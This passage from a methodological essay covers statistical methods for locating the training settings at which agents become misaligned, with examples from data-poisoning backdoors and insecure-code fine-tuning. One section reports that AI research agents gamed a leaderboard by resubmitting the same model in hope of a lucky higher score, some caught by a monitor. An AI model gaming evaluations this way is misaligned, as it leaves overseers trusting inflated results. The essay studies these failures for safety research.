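They also describe a real trial, by Neuenschwander and colleagues, that began with a prior favouring dose 10 out of 15. After the first 16 patients had no toxic reactions, the doctors moved up to dose 7, and the next two patients both had toxic reactions. The model still recommended moving up to dose 9. The researchers stopped the trial, switched to a curve with two unknown parameters and a rule that penalized toxicity more heavily, and settled on dose 6. At the end, the original model would still have recommended dose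 8.

### Priors from small models

Small models are an obvious source of priors because they take much less compute to train. A team could find the threshold in a small model with dozens of runs, then use the result to choose a handful of settings for a large one. This works only if the threshold stays at roughly the same value as the model grows.

Data poisoning shows that the choice of axis can determine whether a prior transfers from small models to large ones. For the backdoors that Souly and colleagues studied, a prior on the number of poisoned documents would have transferred well. A prior on their share of the training text would not have, because 250 documents made up a share about 22 times smaller for the largest model than for the smallest. A prior on the share, centred on the smallest model's result with a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude, would miss the largest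 model's result by nearly three standard deviations.

Sometimes a small model has no threshold to transfer to a larger one. Most of the smaller models that Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned on insecure code did not become misaligned on either seed, while some of the largest did. A team that studied only the small models might have concluded that insecure code was harmless. Pan and colleagues found sudden changes in behavior as models grew, which a prior based on gradual trends would not predict. The steepness of the transition may also change, since Zhao and colleagues found that models of different depths formed different clusters when trained on the same mixture.

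Psychophysicists face a similar question when they use data from earlier participants. *Comparison of methods for quick estimation of psychometric thresholds* considers a strong prior appropriate for contrast vision if everyone tested has the same kind of curve. It uses a flat prior for depth perception, where performance falls at high intensities in an unknown proportion of people.

A team can estimate how far to trust its small models by measuring the threshold at two or three sizes. If the midpoint shifts by 0.3 on the log scale for each tenfold increase in size, a prior for a model 100 times larger should allow for a shift of at least 0.6. The team can also give 20% of the prior probability to a flat distribution over the whole range. Every setting then keeps at least a fifth of the probability a flat prior would give it, so a moderate number of surprising results can correct a bad guess.

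### From a threshold to a boundary

If the maze team varies the learning rate as well as the share of distinguishing levels, each learning rate may have its own threshold. These thresholds form a curve that separates settings where most agents fail from settings where most succeed. With three hyperparameters, the boundary is a surface. Statisticians call the search for such a boundary "level-set estimation".

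With several hyperparameters, a logistic curve along one axis is not enough, so researchers often use a Gaussian process classifier. It assigns every setting a hidden score f, and the failure probability is Φ(f), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A score of 0 means a 50% chance of failure, and a score of −1.28 means 10%. The model assumes that nearby settings have similar scores, so a failed run raises the estimated score at its own setting and, to a lesser extent, at neighbouring ones. Far from any run, the scores remain highly uncertain.

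At each setting, the model gives an estimated score μ and an uncertainty σ. If γ is the score that corresponds to the target, the probability that the setting is on the safe side of the boundary is

Φ((γ − μ)/σ)

For example, a 10% target gives γ = −1.28, so a setting with μ = −2 and σ = 0.6 has an 88% chance of being on the safe side.

Tuning software often uses the same kind of model with a rule called expected improvement, which chooses the run expected to beat the best result so far by the largest amount. Like any tuning rule, it would move the sweep away from the boundary, towards settings where nearly every agent succeeds. Reducing uncertainty everywhere would also waste runs, because the team doesn't need to know whether the failure probability far from the boundary is 97% or 99%.

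The straddle rule, which Bryan and colleagues developed in 2005, gives each setting the score

−|μ − γ| + 1.96σ

and tests the setting with the highest one. The formula favours settings that are close to the boundary or very uncertain. Suppose the target is 50%, so γ is 0. A setting with μ = 0 and σ = 0.3 scores 0.59, while one with μ = 1 and σ = 1 scores 0.96. The team would test the more uncertain setting, even though its estimate is farther from the boundary. The weakness of this rule is that uncertainty is usually greatest at the edges of the range, where there are runs on only one side, so the team may end up testing there too often.

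### Looking ahead to the next result

A look-ahead rule is based on how each possible result would change the model. Earlier methods mostly assumed continuous measurements with Gaussian noise, for which the updated model has a simple formula. The updated model has no simple formula for yes-or-no results, but Letham, Guan and colleagues (2022), in *Look-Ahead Acquisition Functions for Bernoulli Level Set Estimation*, found an exact formula for the probability that any setting lies on one side of the boundary after a hypothetical result elsewhere. This lets look-ahead rules be computed efficiently for yes-or-no results.

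One of their rules uses the expected change in the size of the region on one side of the boundary. Suppose the model expects 40 of 100 reference settings to be on the failing side. A run in the middle of the range has an even chance of failing, and would change that number to 46 if it failed or 34 if it succeeded, so the expected change is 6. A run at the edge might change the number only to 41 or 39, an expected change of 1, so the team would choose the run in the middle. Another rule uses the expected reduction in classification errors, and another uses the expected reduction in entropy.

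These rules are global because they add up the effects over the whole range. Local versions include only what a run would reveal about its own setting, and they favour the edges for the same reason the straddle rule does.

Letham and colleagues compared eight strategies on artificial problems with two, six and eight dimensions. One strategy was a Sobol sequence, whose points did not depend on the results. They repeated each test 280 times and scored the predicted boundary by its mean squared error.

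In two dimensions, all the strategies designed for boundaries beat the Sobol sequence, and the straddle rule was among the best. In eight dimensions, the straddle rule and both local rules did considerably worse than the Sobol sequence. The local rule based on entropy also did considerably worse in six dimensions. It placed 99% of its tests there near an edge, compared with 55% for the rule based on expected change in size and 47% for the Sobol sequence. The global rules based on size and on entropy did well on every problem.

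The results were similar for a real visual task with eight varying properties. The team fitted a model to 1,000 answers from one of the researchers and used it to simulate further answers. The global rules again did best, while the straddle and local rules did no better than the Sobol sequence.

The straddle rule is therefore a reasonable choice for a maze team with two hyperparameters, and it is easy to program. With six or more, a global rule is safer, and even a Sobol sequence may do better than the straddle rule. Computing time is no obstacle, since choosing the next test usually took less than a second.

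In most of these tests, a single answer was noisier, relative to the range being measured, than a single training run is. In a task with two possible answers, the chance of being correct ranges from 50% to 100%, and the standard deviation of a single answer at the 75% threshold is 0.43, nearly as large as the whole range of 0.5. For a failure probability that ranges from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of a single run at the 50% threshold is 0.5, or half the range. Single runs are still very noisy, but locating a boundary should take somewhat fewer trials than it did in those tests.

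### Phase diagrams in physics

Physicists draw similar boundaries when they map the phases of a material, such as solid, liquid and gas, at different temperatures and pressures. In *Active Learning for Discovering Complex Phase Diagrams with Gaussian Processes*, Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2024) used a rule much like the one based on expected change in size. For each possible measurement, they calculated how much of the predicted diagram would change, averaged over the possible results.

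They applied it to a simulated magnetic material with three phases. When they varied two quantities over a grid of 441 points, their method classified more than 95% of the points correctly after 37 measurements, and all of them after 141. With three quantities and 1,210 points, it needed about 99 measurements to pass 95% and 440 to classify them all correctly. In both cases, measuring about 8% of the points was enough for 95% accuracy.

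That percentage depends on how fine the grid is. If the researchers had doubled the number of points along each axis of the two-dimensional grid, 37 measurements would have been only 2% of the total, and the error would probably have been similar. The number of measurements is a better guide than the percentage for planning a sweep.

It is also an optimistic guide, because these simulations gave a definite phase at each point, whereas maze agents near the boundary fail about half the time. Zhu and colleagues did test a simpler diagram with two phases and random errors in the measured position. Their method's error fell from 7.1% after 10 measurements to 1.8% after 50, compared with 3.3% and 5.2% for two older methods. However, they gave their method the size of the measurement errors, which the older methods couldn't use.

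One of the older methods took new measurements only along the boundary it had already predicted. On a diagram with four phases, it never tested for other phases in regions it treated as settled. A team looking for alignment failures should therefore reserve some runs for regions where it expects none.

### The cost of more axes

The number of runs needed grows quickly with the number of axes. If each axis has 10 settings, a threshold on one axis lies between two neighbouring settings. A boundary across two axes passes through at least 10 or so cells of the grid, and one across three axes passes through about 100. Because results vary between seeds, each cell would need several runs, so 48 runs would probably be too few to locate such a boundary without further assumptions.

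A Gaussian process reduces the number by assuming the boundary is smooth. Suppose the maze team places 12 runs near the threshold at each of four learning rates, spread over two factors of ten. If it analyses each learning rate separately, it gets four thresholds, each with an interval of about a factor of 2.1. If the boundary is a straight line on logarithmic axes, the team can fit the line to all 48 results, which narrows the interval to a factor of about 1.5 in the middle of the range and 1.9 at the ends. If the boundary bends, the fitted line will be wrong in places and these intervals will be too narrow.

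Kearns, Jedynak and Lipor (2023), in *A Finite-Horizon Approach to Active Level Set Estimation*, also divide a two-dimensional problem into a series of one-dimensional searches. They wanted to map wildfire smoke with a drone, so their method balances accuracy against distance travelled. On real air-quality data, it had about a fifth of the error of competing methods at less than half the cost. A training team doesn't have to travel between settings, so it may not see the same advantage. Without a penalty for distance, the search becomes ordinary bisection.

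The experimenter also has to choose how smooth the model is. Letham and colleagues used a model that assumes very smooth changes, while Zhu and colleagues used one that allows abrupt ones. A model that is too smooth spreads a sudden jump over neighbouring settings, which makes the transition look wider than it is. If the model is too rough, nearby runs provide little information about a setting, so the sweep needs more runs.

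Zhu and colleagues also assume that each phase forms one connected region, with no isolated patches inside another phase. This is reasonable for many materials, but nobody has established it for alignment failures. If agents failed only in a small region of learning rates and shares, a Gaussian process could predict with high confidence that the region was safe, because all the surrounding runs had succeeded.

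### Fractal boundaries

Sohl-Dickstein (2024), in *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, found no smoothness at all in the boundary between settings where training converges and settings where it diverges, meaning that the error grows instead of settling down. He trained networks with a single hidden layer of 16 units and mostly varied two learning rates, one for each layer of weights. He then zoomed in on the boundary, doubling the magnification about 50 times, and new detail kept appearing over more than ten orders of magnitude. The same happened in all six versions of the experiment, including one with a different activation function and one that trained on small random batches of data.

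The fractal dimension D measures how rough such a boundary is. On a two-dimensional map, it is 1 for a smooth curve and approaches 2 for a boundary so intricate that it nearly fills an area. If a grid has spacing h, the share of the map in cells that contain part of the boundary is roughly proportional to

h^(2 − D)

For a smooth curve, halving the spacing halves this uncertain area. *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025), a follow-up on language-model architectures, gives Sohl-Dickstein's dimensions as 1.17 to 1.98. At 1.55, which he found for one of the versions, halving the spacing reduces the uncertain area by only 27%. At 1.98, the reduction is about 1%, so extra runs would hardly improve the map.

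These results don't show that alignment thresholds are fractal. Sohl-Dickstein looked at whether training converged, and a model can converge and still pursue the wrong goal. He also chose by hand which regions to magnify, and he notes that some parts of the boundary must be smooth. For example, if the first layer's learning rate is close to zero, training reduces to linear regression, which has no fractal boundary. *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (2024) adds small ripples to simple loss functions and finds that the boundary becomes fractal only when the ripples are large enough to make the loss non-convex, so that it no longer curves upwards everywhere.

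Another reason for caution is that Sohl-Dickstein used the same initial weights and data for every setting in a map. A different seed would probably give a different boundary, and the failure probability p(x) averages over seeds. That average could change smoothly even if the boundary for every seed were fractal, although he didn't test this. A team that reuses one seed at every setting is therefore more exposed to these irregularities than one that uses a new seed for each run.

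Divergence can still interfere with a search for misalignment. Sohl-Dickstein points out that the best hyperparameters are often close to the edge of instability, so a team that varies a well-tuned learning rate may cross that edge. If the team counted diverged runs as alignment failures, it could mistake this ragged edge for the boundary between aligned and misaligned agents. Zhu and colleagues' method accepts any number of phases, so the team could instead map diverged runs, misaligned agents and aligned agents as three phases.

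## How much confidence a located threshold deserves

The simplest result a sweep can give is a bracket, in which every run at one setting fails and every run at the next succeeds. With three runs at each setting, if the setting made no difference, the three failures could fall among the six runs in 20 equally likely ways. Only two of these separate the settings perfectly, so a split that clean would happen by chance 10% of the time, which is the two-sided p-value of Fisher's exact test. With four runs at each setting, the probability drops to 2/70, or about 3%, so four runs per setting is the fewest that passes the usual 5% cutoff.

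Even a significant difference doesn't show that the 50% threshold lies between the two settings. At a setting where exactly half the seeds fail, three runs will all fail one time in eight, and it takes five runs to bring that chance below 5%. In the maze example, only 28% of sweeps have all five agents fail at a share of 0.01 and all five succeed at 0.1, so a team that requires unanimous results will often need to compare settings that are further apart.

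Thresholds bracketed with few seeds can mislead in practice. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) studied grokking, in which a model suddenly generalizes long after it has fitted its training data. The model had only about 12,000 parameters, so many runs were feasible. In a pilot on one arithmetic task, none of three seeds generalized when the training data covered 20% of the possible inputs, and all three did at 40%, so Ootani provisionally put the threshold at about 40%. With ten seeds, three generalized at 20% and nine at 30%, so the point at which half the seeds succeed is probably between those two values. Even ten seeds leave a lot of doubt, because three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 11% to 60%.

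### What clean runs can rule out

If the failure probability at a setting is p, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper limit after n clean runs:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Clean runs | Upper limit on the failure probability |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 29 | 9.8% |
| 48 | 6.0% |
| 59 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

The maze team could use its whole budget on one setting, see no failures, and still be unable to show that fewer than 5% of agents fail there. These figures also assume that no run fails. If the true failure rate is 1%, 59 runs have only a 55% chance of producing no failures, and after a single failure the team needs 93 runs in total to get the upper limit on the failure rate below 5%. Even at a share of 1, where 0.2% of agents fail, 299 runs have only about an even chance of producing no failures, and in CoinRun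 they would take almost 9,000 hours.

If the failure rate can only fall as the share rises, clean runs at riskier settings count towards the total for a safer one. But the team has to choose the range of settings before seeing the results, because if it starts counting just above the last failure, every run it counts will be clean.

A fitted curve can help, but only up to a point. Oron gives a rough benchmark for the variance of an estimated threshold:

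t(1 − t) / (n · f²)

If the failure probability follows a logistic curve with scale s, the standard error of a threshold located with n runs is 2s/√n where the failure probability is 50%, 3.3s/√n where it is 10% and 10s/√n where it is 1%. Locating the 1% threshold as precisely as the 50% threshold therefore takes about 25 times as many runs, even if the team already knows the curve's steepness and puts every run in the best place.

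### Intervals from a fitted curve

Most sweeps produce a mixture of results instead of a clean bracket, and the team estimates the threshold by fitting a curve. In the maze example, the threshold for a target t is

x = m + c · s, where c = ln((1 − t)/t)

The multiplier c is 0 for a 50% target, 2.2 for 10% and 4.6 for 1%. There are four common ways to put an interval around the estimate.

The delta method treats the threshold as a straight-line function of the fitted parameters. Its variance is

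V(m) + 2c · C(m, s) + c² · V(s)

where V is a variance and C a covariance. At the midpoint c is 0, so only the first term remains. For rarer failures, uncertainty about the steepness soon dominates. The method is quick, but it always gives an interval that is symmetrical on the axis used for the fit, and this is a poor approximation when the steepness is uncertain.

To build Fieller's interval, the team tests every possible threshold x and keeps those where the fitted log-odds of failure don't differ significantly from the target log-odds. If the data give little evidence that the curve slopes, the interval extends to infinity in one or both directions, as it should, because a flat curve has no threshold.

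To find a profile-likelihood interval, the team fixes the threshold at each candidate value and refits the steepness. The interval includes the candidate if the log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability of the observed results) is less than 1.92 below its value at the best fit. The interval can be lopsided, as it should be here.

The table compares these three methods on 48 log-uniform runs whose results closely match the true maze curve. The true thresholds are 0.030 and 0.11.

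| Method | 50% threshold | 10% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Delta method | 0.014 to 0.062 | 0.034 to 0.33 |
| Profile likelihood | 0.014 to 0.065 | 0.043 to 0.55 |
| Fieller | 0.011 to 0.083 | 0.048 to beyond 1 |

The two methods give similar intervals for the midpoint. For the 10% threshold, the delta-method interval ends at 0.33, while the profile-likelihood interval extends to 0.55. A cautious developer cares most about the upper end, so profile likelihood is the better default.

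The team can bootstrap a confidence interval for the threshold without a formula. It draws 48 runs with replacement from the original 48, refits the curve, repeats this a few thousand times, and takes the middle 95% of the fitted thresholds as the interval. It must resample whole runs, not individual answers, so that the interval reflects the differences between seeds.

Some resamples may never cross the target, and dropping them without reporting them makes the interval too narrow. Pinto counted these resamples in the steering experiments and rejected any estimate where they exceeded 10% of the total. One estimate, rejected at 12%, would have been the largest shift in its comparison.

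### When no run falls inside the transition

All four methods break down if every run below some setting fails and every run above it succeeds. The steeper the logistic curve, the better it fits such data, so there is no best estimate of s. Software typically stops at an arbitrary steep curve and prints an enormous standard error, which makes the delta method useless and Fieller's interval infinite. The bootstrap interval is too narrow instead, because every resample is also perfectly separated and so the interval can never be wider than the gaps between the settings.

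When three runs all pass at one end of the bracket and three all fail at the other, the profile likelihood's 95% interval for the threshold is exactly the bracket. That range is plausible, but 95% is too much confidence, because three runs will all fail one time in eight at a setting where only half the seeds fail. The team should instead report the bracket with exact binomial limits on the failure rate at each end.

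A clean split between two tested values can also limit how wide the transition is. Suppose eight agents all fail at a share of 0.01 and eight all succeed at 0.1. If the curve is logistic and its transition spans more than 1.4 factors of ten, the chance of such a clean split is less than 5%, wherever the midpoint is.

In *Up-and-Down*, a review of staircase designs, Oron and Flournoy (2024) generally advise against logistic fits, partly because there is a considerable chance that no estimate exists. A Bayesian prior solves that problem but may influence the result too strongly. They recommend centred isotonic regression, which assumes only that the curve never changes direction. The method merges neighbouring failure rates that are in the wrong order into one point at their average position, then joins all the points with straight lines.

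Suppose 7 of 8 agents fail at a share of 0.01, 3 of 8 at 0.02, 5 of 8 at 0.04 and 1 of 8 at 0.08. The middle two rates are in the wrong order. Merging them gives 8 failures in 16 runs, so the estimated 50% threshold is a share of about 0.028, halfway between 0.02 and 0.04 on the logarithmic axis. Ordinary isotonic regression would give a flat stretch at 50% from 0.02 to 0.04.

### How much depends on the shape of the curve

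Suppose the maze team has measured, without error, a failure rate of 82.4% at a share of 0.012 and 17.6% at a share of 0.073. Many curves pass through both points, and the table gives the thresholds for four of them.

| Curve | 50% | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.030 | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| Cumulative normal | 0.030 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Complementary log-log (asymmetrical) | 0.026 | 0.12 | 0.80 |
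| Cauchy (long tails) | 0.030 | 0.16 | never reached |

The choice of curve changes the 50% threshold by at most 16%, the 10% threshold by a factor of up to 1.6, and the 1% threshold so much that the estimate is hardly worth reporting. More data won't easily show which curve is right. At a share of 0.28, the normal curve predicts that 1% of agents fail and the logistic curve predicts 2%, and telling them apart there would take several hundred runs.

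A background failure rate of 5% removes the 1% threshold altogether. It also moves the 10% threshold from 0.11 to 0.16, but the 50% threshold only from 0.030 to 0.032.

A team that extrapolates in a straight line from its safe settings to the point where failures become common can also overestimate that threshold and treat unsafe settings as safe. *Is the Linear Threshold Good Enough?* (2026) works through a logistic curve on which 4.7% of cases show harm at a dose of zero. Extending the slope at zero in a straight line puts the 10% threshold at a dose of 1.455. The true value is 1.004, so the estimate is 45% too high, and the real rate at the estimated dose is nearly 14%. Allowing for the curvature at zero reduces the error to 4.9%.

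Midpoint estimates also depend on which curve is fitted, and the size of Pinto's estimated shifts varied up to threefold with that choice. The direction of the shifts was much more stable. In each case that passed the validity checks, at least 93% of 56 analyses agreed on it. Pinto also compared each fitted shift with one read directly from where the measured responses crossed 50%. The two disagreed in direction in two of eight cases, both of which a separate check had already excluded. This comparison needs no new runs, and a disagreement is a good reason to distrust the fit.

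### What adaptive designs do to the estimates

Choosing settings in response to earlier results might seem to invalidate an ordinary curve fit, but the fit itself doesn't need to change. Flournoy and Oron (2018), in *Statistical Implications of Informative Dose Allocation in Binary Regression*, point out that the likelihood keeps its usual form under mild conditions. If T of the N runs at a setting fail, that setting contributes the factor

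p^T · (1 − p)^(N − T)

and the likelihood is the product of these factors over all settings. The rule for choosing settings uses only results the team has already seen, so it doesn't favour any curve over another and drops out. For the same reason, a Bayesian design needs no correction for having chosen its settings adaptively.

The observed failure rate T/N at a setting is a different matter, because N now depends on the results. Flournoy and Oron show that its average is

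p − Cov(T/N, N) / E[N]

where Cov is the covariance between the rate and the number of runs, and E[N] is the average number of runs. Suppose half the seeds fail at some setting. A team trains one agent there, moves on for good if it fails, and trains a second if it succeeds. Half the time it records a rate of 100%, a quarter of the time 50% and a quarter of the time 0%. The average is 62.5%, although every run had a 50% chance of failing.

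The bias can also go the other way. *Unbiased estimation for response adaptive clinical trials* describes a trial that treats 13 patients and continues to 34 only if at least four respond. The estimated response rate in this design is too low on average, which the paper attributes to high estimates going together with large samples.

In a staircase or another search that concentrates on a target, observed rates tend to be too high where the true rate is above the target and too low where it is below (Flournoy and Oron, 2020, *Bias induced by adaptive dose-finding designs*). At a safe share in the maze, for instance, a success sends the staircase back towards the threshold, while a failure sends it to an even safer share, so it must pass through the first one again on its way back. Settings with unlucky early failures therefore collect more runs, which dilute those failures, while settings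 with lucky early successes get fewer runs that could correct their low failure rates.

The bias is close to zero near the target, so it does little harm to the threshold the search was aiming for. Farther away it makes the curve look too steep, and a team that uses a search for the 50% threshold to estimate the 10% threshold will tend to put it too close to the midpoint. Oron and Flournoy advise against such estimates, and add that the bias tends to be stronger in designs that always test at their best estimate. They also suggest a simple correction, which replaces T/N with

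(T + t) / (N + 1)

where t is the target. With a 50% target, no failures in three runs becomes 12.5% instead of zero.

Some researchers estimate the threshold by averaging the settings the staircase visited instead of fitting a curve. In the maze example, the first four runs climb from 0.003 towards the threshold, and including them lowers the average by about 11% after 48 runs and 30% after 16. Oron and Flournoy found that such averages are also inaccurate when the threshold is near the end of the range, and that none of the usual confidence intervals for them is reliable.

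### Onset as the first significant difference

Researchers sometimes define the onset as the first setting that differs significantly from a control, rather than choosing a target failure rate. Schreiber and Goldstein's last safe checkpoint, for example, is the last one without a significant loss of alignment. The problem is that the onset then depends on the sample size.

Suppose the maze team uses Fisher's exact test to compare the runs at each share with an equal number of control runs, none of which fail. The table shows how many failures the team needs for a significant result, and the share at which it has an even chance of seeing that many.

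| Runs at each share | Failures needed | Apparent onset | True failure probability there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0.012 | 84% |
| 8 | 5 | 0.026 | 56% |
| 16 | 5 | 0.051 | 29% |
| 50 | 6 | 0.098 | 11% |
| 100 | 6 | 0.15 | 6% |

The failure curve is the same in every row, but the apparent onset moves by more than a factor of ten. A small study will make the training method look safer than a large study would.

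Noise can even reverse the apparent direction of a change. Nadaf tested models trained on insecure code at steps 180 and 375, with three seeds. At step 180 the average rate of misaligned answers was 2.9%, and the intervals for two of the seeds excluded zero. By step 375 the average had risen to 3.9%, but the intervals were wider and none excluded zero. Judged by significance alone, two of the models would appear to have become misaligned and then recovered, even though the average rate rose.

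*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a capability check with the same weakness. Chen and colleagues had AI agents invent training methods to reduce alignment failures, and rejected a method only if the trained model's 95% interval on a capability test lay entirely below the original model's. With 200 to 300 questions per test, a drop of about 11 points could pass. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten of the best methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, and all ten passed. Chen and colleagues say that the check rules out a collapse in capability but doesn't certify that capability is unchanged.

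A better rule is to set a tolerance, such as 5%, and the team could then call a checkpoint safe only if the upper limit on its misalignment rate is below that. A small study would then find fewer safe checkpoints than a large one, and extra data can only be expected to help.

### Searching until a jump appears

Every choice in the analysis is another chance to find a threshold that isn't there. Suppose the failure probability is 50% everywhere, and a team trains three agents at each of eight settings. In about 19% of such sweeps, all three agents will fail at one setting and all three will succeed at a neighbouring one. The p-value of 0.10 for that result assumes the pair of settings was chosen in advance, so it understates how easily chance could produce the result if the team picks the most striking pair afterwards.

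Each additional choice of measure, cutoff or axis gives another chance to find a threshold that isn't real. Four measures, three cutoffs and two axes give 24 versions of one sweep. If these were independent, at least one would pass a 5% significance test by chance 71% of the time. They overlap, so the real figure is lower, but still well above 5%. Comparing the results across every combination, as Domingues and colleagues do for model rankings, checks whether the threshold depends on these choices.

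Choosing questions after seeing the answers has a similar effect. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that Betley and colleagues picked their 8 standard questions afterwards because they had shown interesting behavior. The 48 questions Betley and colleagues had registered in advance gave a much lower misalignment rate. The units on the axis also matter. Pinto had explained some disagreements between two estimators with a correlation of 0.89 across seven cases. When Pinto measured the disagreements as fractions instead of in dose units, which differ between models, the correlation fell to 0.32.

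The AI agents that Chen and colleagues studied exploited noise more directly. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating, and in 26 of these the agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a higher score. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one flagged method, a lucky rerun of a method that already worked well, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became the reported result.

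Honest searches have a milder version of the problem. Chen and colleagues note that their best score for each failure is biased upwards because it is the highest of roughly 150. If all 150 methods were equally good, the top score would be about 2.6 standard errors above their true score.

The equivalent in a threshold search is rerunning a failed agent because the failure "looked like a bad seed". If the maze team repeats every failure once and keeps the better result, an agent counts as failing only if both runs fail, which lowers the apparent 50% threshold from 0.030 to 0.018 and the 10% threshold from 0.11 to 0.047. Rerunning crashed runs is legitimate as long as the rule for what counts as a crash doesn't depend on how the agent behaved.

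### Confirmation with fresh seeds

Before the sweep starts, the team should write down the measure, the cutoffs, the axis, the target failure rate and how it will fit the curve. Chen and colleagues similarly required each of their agents to write up its method before training, and the system froze the text so that nobody could adjust the explanation to suit the result. They also chose the final methods on one test and evaluated them on another that they had not used to make the choice.

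A claim that failures jump should also be tested against a smooth curve. *The Ignition Index* (2026), which looks for abrupt changes between the layers of language models, compares a straight line, an S-shaped curve and a step. It calls the data consistent with both a gradual change and a step unless the step scores at least 4 points better on AICc, which rewards a good fit and penalizes extra parameters. With 48 runs that each fail or succeed, a pure jump can never reach that margin, because a steep enough logistic curve fits just as well and the jump gains only about 2 points from having one parameter fewer. Such a sweep can at most show that the transition is narrower than some limit.

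The team can then test its claim on new runs. If it suspects a jump at a share of 0.03, it can train six agents at 0.02 and six at 0.045, all with fresh seeds. If the jump is real, all six agents at 0.02 should fail and all six at 0.045 should succeed. Under the true curve, with s = 0.25, the failure rates are 67% and 33%, so such a clean split would occur less than 1% of the time. If it did occur, it would rule out transitions wider than about 0.6 orders of magnitude, as long as the midpoint is near 0.03. The settings need to be close to the supposed jump because at 0.001 and 1, a jump and the true curve would give nearly the same results.

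Holding back 12 of the 48 runs for this purpose widens the main interval only slightly, from a factor of about 1.5 to 1.6. Twelve runs can't confirm a threshold for rare failures, though, because showing that fewer than 10% of agents fail at a setting takes 29 runs there without a failure.

The confirmation runs should also use the same hardware and software as the sweep. Ootani trained a model twice from each of 300 seeds, once with one processor thread and once with four, which changes only the order in which the computer adds numbers. Forty-nine seeds switched between success and failure, but the total number of successes hardly changed, at 74 and 81. In earlier, smaller samples, changing the number of threads had seemed to cut the success rate from 95% to 55%. Ootani nearly drew three such false conclusions before running more seeds.

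A formula that fits the original data perfectly can still fail this kind of test. Pinto's formula correctly ordered the shifts of the first four models, and then of five. Before testing a sixth, Gemma-3-12B, Pinto registered a prediction that its shift would be positive and the largest of all relative to the model's scale, but the measured shift was clearly negative.
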